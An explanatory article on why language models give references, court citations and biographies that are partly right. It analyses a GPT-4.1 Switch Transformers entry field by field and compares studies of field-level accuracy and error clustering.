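# Why language models recall references and other multi-part facts partly right

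## Partly right references and how a model stores facts

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these models on vast numbers of web pages, books and articles, and the trained models can then answer many factual questions without looking anything up. They also make false statements in fluent prose, which researchers call hallucinations. Some hallucinations are entirely invented, but others are only partly wrong. For example, a model asked for a scholarly reference often names a real paper but gives the wrong co-authors, year or page numbers. These partial errors are easy to miss because a reader who searches for the title will find it. Models make the same kind of error in court citations and in the dates and places in biographies.

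### One reference, field by field

Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. In 68 of them, the paper existed but some of the details given were wrong. One of these was for "Switch Transformers: Scaling to Trillion Parameter Models with Simple and Efficient Sparsity" (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2022), a well-known Google paper on building very large models efficiently. The table compares GPT-4.1's entry with the journal's record.

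| Field | GPT-4.1's entry | Journal's record |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Switch Transformers: Scaling to Trillion Parameter Models… | the same |
| First author | Shazeer | Fedus |
| Co-authors | He, Strope, Roy, Wu | Zoph, Shazeer |
| Year | 2023 | 2022 |
| Venue | Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems | Journal of Machine Learning Research |
| Volume | 36 | 23 |
| Issue | none | 120 |
| Pages | 8580–8594 | 1–39 |

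A reference is a composite fact, a fact made of several parts that belong together. Each part, called a field, gives one attribute (such as a venue or year) of the same subject, here the paper. An answer that identifies a real item but gets at least one field wrong is a near miss. GPT-4.1's entry is a rather bad near miss because only its title is correct. Even so, it scored 0.864 on the text similarity measure Niimi used, where 1 is a perfect match. A long correct title presumably raises such a score a lot, so scoring each field separately is safer.

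Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, label most of the ways these fields are wrong. A missing field is in the true record but not in the answer, like issue 120. A substituted field holds a wrong value that belongs to another real item. The venue is a clear case, because the NeurIPS proceedings exist but don't include this paper. A fabricated field holds a value that nobody can trace to any real item. The page range is probably fabricated, though a real article could fill exactly pages 8580 to 8594.

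The author list contains one true author, moved from last place to first, and four wrong names. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, argue that it is unfair to mark a partly correct list simply right or wrong. They instead calculate an error rate by dividing the number of names the model added or left out by the number of distinct names across the true and generated lists. This entry has one match, four additions and two omissions, so its error rate is six sevenths, or 0.86, compared with 1 for a list with no correct names.

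The year shows how much the labels depend on tracing where a wrong value came from. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) first posted the paper in January 2021 and the journal version followed in 2022, so 2023 is not a mix-up between versions. The year could be called borrowed from any of the thousands of real papers dated 2023, but that explains little. (In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, no wrong year was labeled "substituted".) A likelier source is Niimi's prompt, which included an answer template with 2023 as the example year. All four near misses printed in Niimi's error analysis have that year. Niimi instead interprets the wrong years as the model's estimate of when research on a topic was most active. The template cannot be the full explanation, since other entries from the same prompt have correct years such as 2020 and 2021.

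### How a model writes a reference

GPT-4.1 had no search tool in this test, so everything it wrote had to come from the prompt or from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In training, the model processes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Facts enter the weights only as a by-product of this process. Parametric memory is what a model can produce from its weights alone.

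Learning to predict text teaches a model general patterns as well as particular facts. A model that has read many reference lists can predict that a machine-learning venue will follow a machine-learning title, and that a certain year goes with a certain volume number, without having stored the reference in question. Zhong and colleagues expect frequent facts to be reinforced and rare ones to be more open to error. When the model has stored a fact only weakly, the general pattern still leads it to produce a value of the right type.

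Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a hidden state, a vector of numbers that represents the token in its context, and passes it to the next layer. Each layer does this with two components, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention lets the hidden state of one token draw on those of the tokens before it, so that information about a title can reach the place where the model is about to write a venue. The feed-forward network then transforms each hidden state separately. (In the Switch Transformers paper, Fedus and colleagues replaced the single feed-forward network in a layer with several, and sent each token to one of them.) The model uses the last hidden state to compute the probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

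So the model never retrieves a reference as one object. It writes the fields in order, and the probability of the whole record is a product:

P(record) = P(authors) × P(year, given authors) × P(title, given authors and year) × …

with the prompt as a given throughout. The order matters more than one might expect. Niimi's template put the authors first, then the year, then the title. If GPT-4.1 kept to that order, it wrote "Shazeer" and the four other names before a single word of "Switch Transformers" was on the page. The hidden states may already have carried something about the coming title, but the written text did not yet pin the authors down. That is a different task from the one that Zhong and colleagues set, in which the model sees the title and year and has to name the authors.

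The later fields show the same dependence. Oh, Naumann and colleagues (2023) edited volume 36 of the NeurIPS proceedings for the December 2023 conference, so 36 is the correct volume given "NeurIPS" and "2023". In another of Niimi's examples, GPT-4.1 changed the year of a *Communications of the ACM* article from 2020 to 2023 and its volume from 63 to 66, which fits the new year at one volume a year. Two fields are wrong in each case, but the second follows correctly from the first.

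A model that writes in order can, in principle, produce flawless references. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives the standard defence: by the chain rule of probability, some next-token predictor can fit any distribution of texts. The objection is that a real model makes mistakes, and each one becomes part of the text from which it predicts the rest. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built question sets on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false explanation to support it. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%. These mistakes were in explanations, but in references too, a false statement late in an answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) also traced the growth of errors within a response to the model's conditioning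 on its earlier output.

A model filling in a form has less room than a person to leave out an uncertain page range, because the likely continuation after the label "pages" is a pair of numbers. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured the effect of the form by changing only the answer format. One question was how people had reacted to a social-media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies. GPT-5.5 declined to describe the reaction in 98% of trials when answering in prose, but invented a value in all 40 trials when the format had a required field for sentiment. When the format included an explicit option to answer "insufficient evidence", GPT-5.5 invented nothing, but the nine open-weight models in the test still made up answers in 60 to 100% of trials.

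Usman's models could detect that the replies were missing from the input. It is presumably harder for a model to detect that a page range is missing from its own weights. Niimi instructed GPT-4.1 in the prompt to leave a field empty if unsure, which seems inconsistent with Niimi's remark that the format effectively ruled out "I don't know". GPT-4.1 still gave a full set of page numbers for the Switch Transformers entry.

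### Accuracy by field and by record

Per-field accuracy is the share of all fields that are right. Whole-record accuracy is the share of references in which every field is right, and it is usually much lower. Rao and Callison-Burch asked three models for references to 931 papers and found 83.6% of fields correct but only 50.9% of entries correct throughout. (Their models could search the web, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not measure parametric memory.)

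The share of correct fields puts only loose limits on the share of fully correct references. If 100 references have eight fields each, and 131 of the 800 fields are wrong, the error rate is about what Rao and Callison-Burch found. As many as 83 of those references could be fully correct if the errors all fell in the other 17, but none would be if every reference had at least one error. The benchmark had about 8.3 scorable fields per entry, and 0.836 raised to that power is roughly 0.23, so about 23% of entries would have been fully correct if every field were equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others. The actual figure was more than twice that, so the errors must be concentrated in the same entries to some degree.

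### Why a field comes out wrong

There are three rival explanations, and they predict different things.

The simplest explanation is that the model never learned the field. The title of a famous paper appears in blogs, lectures and other papers, but its page range appears almost only in reference lists. Niimi explains the Switch Transformers entry this way, as a record whose rarer parts had not appeared often enough. If this is right, no way of asking should produce the true value more often than guessing would.

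Alternatively, the model may have learned the field but be unable to recall it from the question asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use the model's behaviour to tell these two cases apart. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. They count it as known only if the model also answers four differently worded questions about it, two of which run in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts in the test, yet without extra reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third. Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, so models may encode page ranges at a much lower rate.

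The probabilities a model assigns while answering can also suggest that it has stored knowledge it fails to recall. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined nine models' wrong answers to short factual questions. In 16 to 47% of these answers, depending on the model, at least a fifth of the probability had been on tokens that begin the right answer. This probably overstates what the models had stored. In about four fifths of these cases, the model got the first token right and the rest wrong. For example, it might write "Adam Levine" when the answer is "Adam Smith", and probability on "Adam" supports both names. The cases in which the model didn't choose the right first token are clearer evidence, and they make up 3 to 10% of all the errors.

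The remaining explanation is displacement, in which a value from a similar and usually more common record replaces the correct one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, report that models blend several facts into one false statement even when every sentence in the training text is true. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) links the error rate to how much more frequent the dominant fact is. If displacement is the cause, wrong fields should more often be substituted from other records than made up, and the substituted values should tend to be more common than the correct ones. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that about 40 to 70% of the wrong entities models named were more popular than the right answer. This is consistent with displacement, but when the right answer is obscure, almost any wrong answer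 will be more popular.

"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, is an obvious candidate for such a rival in the Switch Transformers entry. Noam Shazeer is an author of both papers, and "Attention Is All You Need" appeared at NeurIPS, so the model could have taken the venue from its record of that paper. But a model that had never learned where the Switch Transformers paper appeared would also fall back on the most familiar venue in the field, and would produce the same entry.

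## What models get right and wrong when asked for references

The Switch Transformers entry is only one example of a faulty reference, so it can't show which fields models usually get wrong. Several research groups have asked models for large numbers of references from memory and checked the answers against bibliographic records. In the two most detailed tests, models got author lists wrong more often than any other field. Results for the other fields differ, largely because the groups counted errors differently.

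### Real papers with the wrong co-authors

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it. The models had to give a title, authors, journal, year and identifier, either a DOI (a permanent code for an article) or the paper's number in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and could not search the web. A paper they named could count as real even if it was not the one removed.

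Topaz and colleagues classed 55.4% of the 24,518 responses as fabricated because the title matched nothing in four bibliographic indexes. Another 30.9% were "verifiable", meaning the title belonged to a real paper and an identifier led to it. In 12.0% the title was real but no identifier led to the paper, and in the remaining 1.7% the model declined to answer. The five models from 2026 did better than the rest but still fabricated 35.3% of their references.

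Among the 7,581 verifiable references, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%. The author list was right in 51.7% of those that named individual authors. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually correct and the errors were in the co-authors. Of the verifiable references with any error, over 90% had one in the author list.

The figures for journal and year are probably a little high. A verifiable reference needs a working identifier, and a DOI often contains an abbreviation of the journal's name and sometimes the year, so a model that gets the DOI right usually gets the journal right too. Among references with a real title but no working identifier, the journal was right in 67.7% and the year in 65.0%. Across both groups, the journal was right in about 89%, the year was right in about 87%, and the identifier worked in 72%.

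Topaz and colleagues describe the wrong co-authors as invented, but they scored only whether the names belong to the paper, which doesn't distinguish fabricated names from substituted ones. Names taken from other papers by the same first author would point to displacement.

The study makes it unlikely that models produce false references by repeating ones they have read. Fifty of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference, which the models could have learned in training. But the models' answers barely resembled those fabrications. The mean title similarity was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers matched in only 0.1% of cases.

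Wrong identifiers are hard to interpret because the model may have recalled another paper's number or made one up. One model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease, but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. By definition this is a substituted field, but a model that made up the digits would produce the same kind of error, because PubMed numbers its records more or less consecutively and almost any number of a suitable size belongs to some paper.

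The models also differed in how often they got the authors of a real paper right:

| Model | Verifiable references (% of responses) | Author list right (% of verifiable references) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o | 47.1 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4 | 21.6 |

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 would score the same on a test that only checked whether papers exist. But Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of its responses, the best result of any model, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.9%. Some of the gap could come from how many authors each model lists, because the scoring rule accepts a list that stops early with "et al.", and a shorter list has fewer names to get wrong. This seems unlikely to explain a difference of 34.7 percentage points.

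Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses, compared with 14.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and less than 3% for every other model. As a result, Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of all responses. But when it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered, fabricated in 13.0% of all responses. So either Opus 4.8 would have done considerably worse than Sonnet 4.5 if it had answered everything, or it often declined on passages where it would not have fabricated a reference.

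### Smaller models and longer lists

In the biomedical test, each developer's smallest model produced fewer verifiable references than its larger ones. For Meta's Llama 4 Scout, 2.2% of references were verifiable, against 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied small models in more detail in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They tested nine openly available models with at most 32 billion weights, much smaller than the leading commercial models.

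Chen and colleagues asked each model for lists of 5, 10 and 15 references on 50 computer-science topics, in eight citation styles, and collected about 108,000 references. They checked each field against OpenAlex, an open index of research, and had GPT-5.4-mini recheck doubtful cases with web search. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

Author lists had the lowest accuracy of any field for every model at every list length. These are the results for four of the models in lists of 15, as percentages of all references:

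| Model | Authors | Title | Year | Venue | DOI | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 7.1 | 29.1 | 27.4 | 23.0 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 3.4 | 10.9 | 21.5 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.1 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 38.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3 | 35.8 | 36.5 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 3.0 |

Citation style made no measurable difference. For any field, the error rates in the best and worst styles were less than four percentage points apart. This suggests that the errors come from the content of the fields and have little to do with their order or punctuation.

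List length mattered much more. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base got 57.1% of titles right in lists of five but only 32.5% in lists of 15. Across all the models, Chen and colleagues found that the first two references in a list were the most accurate, and that errors rose sharply at the third and then levelled off. They suggest that models produce the references they remember most reliably first. But this early accuracy can't explain the whole gap between short and long lists. If the Qwen3 model's accuracy had been level from the third reference onwards, and the same in short and long lists, it would have had to get more than 100% of the first two titles right. Its accuracy must have kept falling further down the list or been lower throughout the longer lists.

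The table also gives evidence on whether training a model to reason harms its recall. DeepSeek made its "distilled" models by training smaller models, in this case Qwen models, on reasoning text written by its larger R1 model. Chen and colleagues conclude that this degrades recall on every field. That holds for the 14B pair, but in the 32B pair the loss is mostly in the DOI and venue, and the distilled model matches its counterpart on authors. In lists of five, it did better on authors (19.8% against 16.0%) and years (47.5% against 43.0%). Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, had little effect. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B were within three points of each other on every field in lists of 15.

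Letting a model reason for longer before it answers seems to make its references more accurate, without changing its weights. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5, which had no search tool, for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, once at low and once at high reasoning effort. High effort raised the share of references that they could match to a real paper from 78.3% to 84.8%, and the share with correct bibliographic details from 61.5% to 71.7%.

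The weights were the same in both conditions, so GPT-5.5 may have recalled details at high effort that it missed at low effort. But the model chose which papers to name, and Mobini and colleagues point out that it may have shifted towards more highly cited or better indexed ones at high effort. Only about 37% of the low-effort references reappeared in the high-effort lists. Comparing the details of only those shared references would test recall better.

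GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are among the newest models in these tests, none of which covers GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

### Why studies rank the fields differently

Topaz and colleagues found the journal right in 97.1% of verifiable references, while the best model in Chen and colleagues' test got 38.6% of venues right in lists of 15. Much of the gap arises because Chen and colleagues also count references to papers that don't exist, which can hardly have a correct venue. Dividing a field's accuracy by the title's accuracy gives an upper limit on how often the field is right when the title is. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, that limit is 96% for venues and 33% for authors, so its results fit the same pattern as the biomedical ones.

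In their review of earlier work, Rao and Callison-Burch report that the title is consistently the most accurate field when the paper exists. Titles score well almost by definition, because researchers usually decide whether a paper exists by searching for its title. If a model recalls the authors, venue and year of a real paper but badly garbles its title, the reference is normally counted as fabricated and does not lower the score for titles.

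The same review puts the DOI last, whereas in the results of Chen and colleagues it ranks anywhere from first to second-last. The method matters here too, because in the biomedical test Topaz and colleagues gave accuracy by field only for references with at least one working identifier, which left out the bad DOIs of all other references. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an experiment that did count such errors. GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health with 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest contained errors, often an incorrect or invalid DOI.

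Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the exception, with 53.5% of DOIs right but only 40.2% of titles. Chen and colleagues suggest that it has memorized an unusually large number of identifiers. The gap may instead come from how they checked the references. When a reference included a DOI, they used it to look up the paper, so a working DOI that belonged to a different paper could have counted as a correct DOI with a wrong title.

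An author list is a composite fact, which makes it harder to get completely right than a year. If a model got each name right 90% of the time, independently, it would produce a perfect list of six names only 53% of the time. So a model could score 51.7% on whole lists even if it got most of the names right. The errors in the biomedical test were not spread evenly, though, since the first author was usually right, perhaps because short citations such as "Fedus et al., 2022" repeat the first author's name and leave out the others. Once a model gets one co-author wrong, that error can also lead to mistakes in the names that follow.

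Some studies score author names much more strictly than others. Topaz and colleagues required the names to be in the right order, each with the right surname and first initial. Mobini and colleagues required the first author's surname to match and the whole list to be at least 50% similar, in any order. A reference with the right first author and several wrong co-authors could pass their test, so their share of correct details is not comparable with the biomedical results.

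### Recombined names and rewritten titles

Accuracy rates give little idea of what the wrong values look like. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-14B, for evidence on 144 questions, using five kinds of prompt. They then read some of the bad references. In what they call "author bricolage", a model combines real-sounding surnames from the right field into an author list that matches no real paper. In "title drift", it closely paraphrases a real title. They also found real venues attached to papers that never appeared there, and correctly formatted DOIs that did not work. They give no counts for these patterns, so it is unclear which is most common.

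Title drift makes it hard to tell a near miss from a fabrication. When a model recalls a real paper but gets the wording of its title wrong, an automatic search will often report that no such paper exists. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had six models fill in missing citations in 63,944 passages, and matched between 39.5% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 81.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the results to real papers. To allow for title drift, its audit of unmatched titles had a separate category for real works with garbled titles. Topaz and colleagues also accept that they may have classed some heavily reworded titles as fabrications.

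Zhao, Tang and Qian scored each reference to handle doubtful cases. The title counts for 60% of the score, the authors' surnames for 20%, the year for 15% and the venue for 5%, and a reference needs at least 0.85 to count as existing. By my calculation, GPT-4.1's Switch Transformers entry would score between 0.70 and 0.80, which puts it in their "unresolved" category.

This reference would be a partial match under the biomedical rule because it has a real title but no identifier. Roughly half of the unresolved references that Zhao, Tang and Qian checked by hand were fabricated, so their unresolved category includes both near misses like this one and papers that don't exist.

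Even a completely fabricated reference can consist mostly of real parts. Naddaf and Quill examine one AI-generated reference, to a 2022 article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The article does not exist, but Schleider has published on its subject, single-session mental-health interventions, and Abel and Weisz have both written papers with Schleider. The volume is plausible for the year, and the DOI begins like those of other articles in the journal.

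The year is the easiest field for a model to match to a request. In one of their five conditions, Zhao, Tang and Qian told the models to cite only papers from a given period, typically the five years up to 2025. The share of references that the researchers could confirm as existing fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Yet no model gave a year outside the period in more than 2.6% of its references. Because the models could follow the date instruction without having enough real papers to cite, a plausible year is poor evidence that a model has recalled anything. The example year in Niimi's prompt also suggested this.

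### Errors in published papers

Authors can correct a model's references before they publish, and they also make mistakes of their own, so audits of published papers need a way to separate the model's errors from the authors'. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, did this by comparing papers from before and after language models came into wide use. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and attributed the rise in unmatched titles to language models. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

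This method overlooks most near misses because it checks only titles. It would count GPT-4.1's Switch Transformers entry as a real reference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues believe that real titles with wrong details are rare compared with the numbers they report. The biomedical results suggest otherwise, at least for unedited model output. Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0% of its references, but 56.7% of its responses named a real paper with a working identifier and got another field wrong. As models get better at naming real papers, checking titles may catch a smaller share of their errors.

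Names in the false references were 22.2% less likely than names in real references to match any researcher's profile. Those that did match belonged to people with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. The false references also tended to list fewer authors.

Most of these titles presumably never existed, so they had no correct authors for prominent names to displace, although the bias toward prominent names is consistent with displacement.

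Two smaller audits looked at author lists. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) compared computer-science conference proceedings from 2021 and 2025. Misspelled, missing and extra names were common in both years, but lists with more than half the names wrong appeared only in 2025. There were 46 such lists, in 15 of 353 papers, including lists from references to papers that could not be found. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 225 errors in the author lists of references whose titles matched a real paper. Most were missing names, a mistake people also make. A mostly wrong list is therefore better evidence of language model use than a list with missing names.

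A strict scoring rule can also treat such gaps arbitrarily. One paper in the computing-education audit is by Krueger, Huang, Liu, Santander, Weimer and Leach. Under the rule in the biomedical test, a list without Leach would be correct because it only stops early, but a list without Liu would be wrong. Zhong and colleagues' error rate would be one sixth for both lists.

Some partly correct references get into print. A 2026 paper in the *International Dental Journal* cited the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac for work he did not recognize. Naddaf and Quill report that the title resembled that of a 2021 preprint of his, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature* and had a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors said that a language model had suggested the reference. Cabanac had never formally published the preprint, so the model had no correct journal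 to recall and gave one of the best-known journals in the world instead.

### Court citations and biographies

A court citation is a composite fact with a stricter format than a reference. In *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), the parts are the parties' names; the volume, series and first page of the printed report; the page that supports the point; the court; and the year. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the cited place in the printed reports.

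One of the mismatches was "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", which leads to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The model may have tied the name to the wrong record, or it may have made up the page number. As with PubMed numbers, a made-up page number will usually lead to a real record, because the printed volumes consist of one decision after another.

About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 probably isn't due to more obscure cases, because the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases. Liu and colleagues counted invented cases and mismatched names together, so we can't tell from these rates how many errors were near misses. They also didn't count wrong page numbers within a case, so the true rate of partial errors is presumably higher.

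These rates are far lower than those for scholarly references, partly because the models could choose which cases to cite. Models did much worse when they were given a citation and asked about the case. In an older dataset, Dahl and colleagues had given four models a case's location in the printed reports and its year, and asked for its main holding. Liu and colleagues checked 300 of the answers by hand and could confirm only 42, even though they had favored answers that the dataset labeled correct. Evidently, a model can write a correct citation after a familiar case name without being able to recall the case from its citation.

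Courts now see such errors regularly. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker covers hallucinations in general, so its total doesn't show how common near misses are.

Biographies are harder to compare with either kind of citation because they have no fixed set of fields. A model can leave out a birthplace it can't reliably recall without the text looking incomplete. The share of correct statements in a biography therefore depends on which facts the model included as well as on what it could recall.

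## Whether the parts of a reference fail together

A model might recall a reference as a unit, so that it tends to get either all the fields or none. Or it might recall each field separately, so that getting the page range wrong doesn't make it more likely to get the year wrong. Near misses show that recall is not strictly all-or-nothing, but the fields could still tend to be right or wrong together. The most detailed evidence comes from the benchmark that Rao and Callison-Burch published in 2026.

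Rao and Callison-Burch chose 931 papers from 40 journals and conferences in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The papers fall into three groups: highly cited ones from 2010 to 2022, little-cited ones from 2015 to 2025, and recent ones from 2025 and 2026. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and first author, and asked for an entry in BibTeX, a standard format for reference data. All three models could search the web. The researchers scored up to nine fields: publication type, authors, title, year, venue, volume, issue number, pages and DOI.

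Gemini got 88.9% of fields right, GPT-5 81.4% and Claude 80.4%. The author field was among the most accurate, at 91.1%, although it was the least accurate in the tests without search. It scored high here mainly because Rao and Callison-Burch checked only the first author's surname, which the prompt had supplied. When they required every surname, accuracy fell to 79.6%. The prompt also supplied the title, but only 80.6% of titles counted as right, mostly because of small formatting differences. The issue number was the least accurate field, at 72.0%. About 60% of the errors were missing fields.

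### More perfect entries than chance predicts

The benchmark had more than twice as many fully correct entries as we would expect if errors were independent. One possible reason is that it mixes famous papers with obscure ones. The table repeats this comparison within each group, again assuming 8.3 scored fields per entry.

| Papers | Fields right (%) | Entries fully right (%) | Fully right if errors were independent (%) |
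|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 92.7 | 64.2 | 53 |
| Little-cited | 82.0 | 47.1 | 19 |
| Recent | 65.0 | 30.4 | 3 |
| All | 83.6 | 50.9 | 23 |

Errors cluster within every group, and differences between the groups explain only a small part of the overall clustering. If errors were independent within each group, about 30% of all entries would be fully right.

However, papers also differ within a group. Zhong and colleagues found that author errors fall steeply as a paper's citations rise, and the popular group alone includes papers with anywhere from a few hundred citations to many thousands. Suppose that a model always got every field right for half of the papers, and had an independent 67% chance of getting each field right for the other half. It would then get about 83.6% of fields and 52% of whole entries right, almost exactly as in the benchmark. Errors would cluster in this example only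 because some papers are harder than others.

The recent papers show that clustering can arise without any stored record. Most of them appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could hardly have memorized them. Yet ten times as many entries were fully right as independence predicts. Claude got 54.7% of fields right for these papers. If its errors were independent, fewer than 1% of its entries would be fully right, but 28.8% were. Search is the likely cause, because a model that finds the publisher's page can get all the fields from it. The popular papers, which the models are most likely to know from memory, have the smallest excess over the prediction, though there is also less room for one.

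Psychologists have faced the same problem with human memory. Horner and Burgess (2013), in *The Associative Structure of Memory for Multi-Element Events*, asked people to imagine 24 events, each with a place, a famous person and an object. They then gave one element of each event and asked for the other two. People recalled both or neither much more often than they would have if the two recalls were independent. But Horner and Burgess reproduced this amount of clustering with a model that stores a separate link between each pair of elements and lets the strength of all the links vary from event to event. So even strong clustering doesn't require a single stored record.

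### Evidence from tests without search

The biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues measured memory without search, so its results might seem better suited to the question. If errors in the journal, year and author list were independent, 48.1% of the verifiable references (0.971 × 0.958 × 0.517) would be right in every field. The observed figure was 48.3%.

This close match is not evidence of independence, because the share of fully correct references had to fall between 44.6% and 51.7%. The lower limit is the share if no reference had more than one wrong field, and the upper limit is the share with correct authors. The range is this narrow because the journal and year were rarely wrong, so author errors could seldom coincide with other errors.

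The two figures also cover slightly different sets of references, because Topaz and colleagues excluded 103 that named no individual author from the 51.7% but counted them as incorrect in the 48.3%. Counting those references as incorrect in both gives an expected rate of 47.4% under independence and a possible range of 43.9 to 51.0%.

The choice of references also hides clustering, because it excludes references with a real title but no working identifier, and the journal was wrong far more often in those. Errors in the identifier and the journal therefore tend to occur together when models work from memory. Differences in how hard papers are to recall would also produce this pattern, as would the journal abbreviations in many DOIs.

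The small models tested by Chen and colleagues also worked from memory, and their errors seem to cluster very strongly in the same references. When asked for lists of five references, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 16.0% of author lists, 45.8% of titles, 43.0% of years, 39.8% of venues and 54.9% of DOIs right. If these parts failed independently, 0.7% of references would be fully right, but 10.5% were.

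Much of this gap must come from references to papers that don't exist, in which almost every field will be wrong. Among the references with a correct title, 23% were fully right. The overall accuracies imply that at most 35% of these references had the right author list, 94% the right year, 87% the right venue and 100% the right DOI. If these fields failed independently, at most 28% of the references would be fully right, which is consistent with the observed 23%. So once the model has produced a real title, the remaining fields may well fail independently.

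### Which fields go wrong together

For each pair of fields in their benchmark, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how often the second field was wrong when the first was wrong. The table compares some of these rates with how often the second field was wrong overall.

| First field wrong | Second field | Chance that the second is also wrong | Second field's overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Title | 0.71 | 0.19 |
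| Title | Authors | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Authors | Year | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Authors | Venue | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Year | DOI | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Venue | DOI | 0.98 | 0.25 |

The difference between 0.71 and 0.33 arises only because titles were marked wrong about twice as often as authors. About 6.3% of entries had both fields wrong. Dividing that by the 8.9% with wrong authors gives 0.71, and dividing it by the 19.4% with wrong titles gives 0.33. An error in either field makes an error in the other about 3.7 times as likely as it is overall. Rao and Callison-Burch take the difference as a sign of two kinds of failure: the model either returns the record of a different paper, so that many fields are wrong at once, or has the right paper but gets a detail wrong. Both kinds occur, but the difference between the two numbers is not evidence for them.

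The association is strong. If errors were independent within the popular, little-cited and recent groups, the chance of a wrong title given wrong authors would be only about 0.25. But an author error here means that the model got the first author's surname wrong or left it out, even though the prompt contained it, so it usually indicates a serious failure. Nearly a tenth of the author errors came from 23 responses with no usable entry, where every field counted as missing.

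Some fields are also marked wrong together because of how the scoring treats preprints. Rao and Callison-Burch accepted any version of a paper they had found, but they found a preprint for only 5 of the initial 247 AI papers. Preprints are far more common than that in AI. A model that cited a preprint they had missed could have its publication type, venue and DOI all marked wrong, although it had not confused the paper with another.

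They also sorted the 1,372 entries that had at least one error:

| Kind of faulty entry | Definition | Entries | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated errors | One or two wrong fields | 895 | 65.2 |
| Mixed | Three or more wrong fields, fewer than three of them substituted | 463 | 33.7 |
| Wholesale substitution | Three or more substituted fields | 14 | 1.0 |

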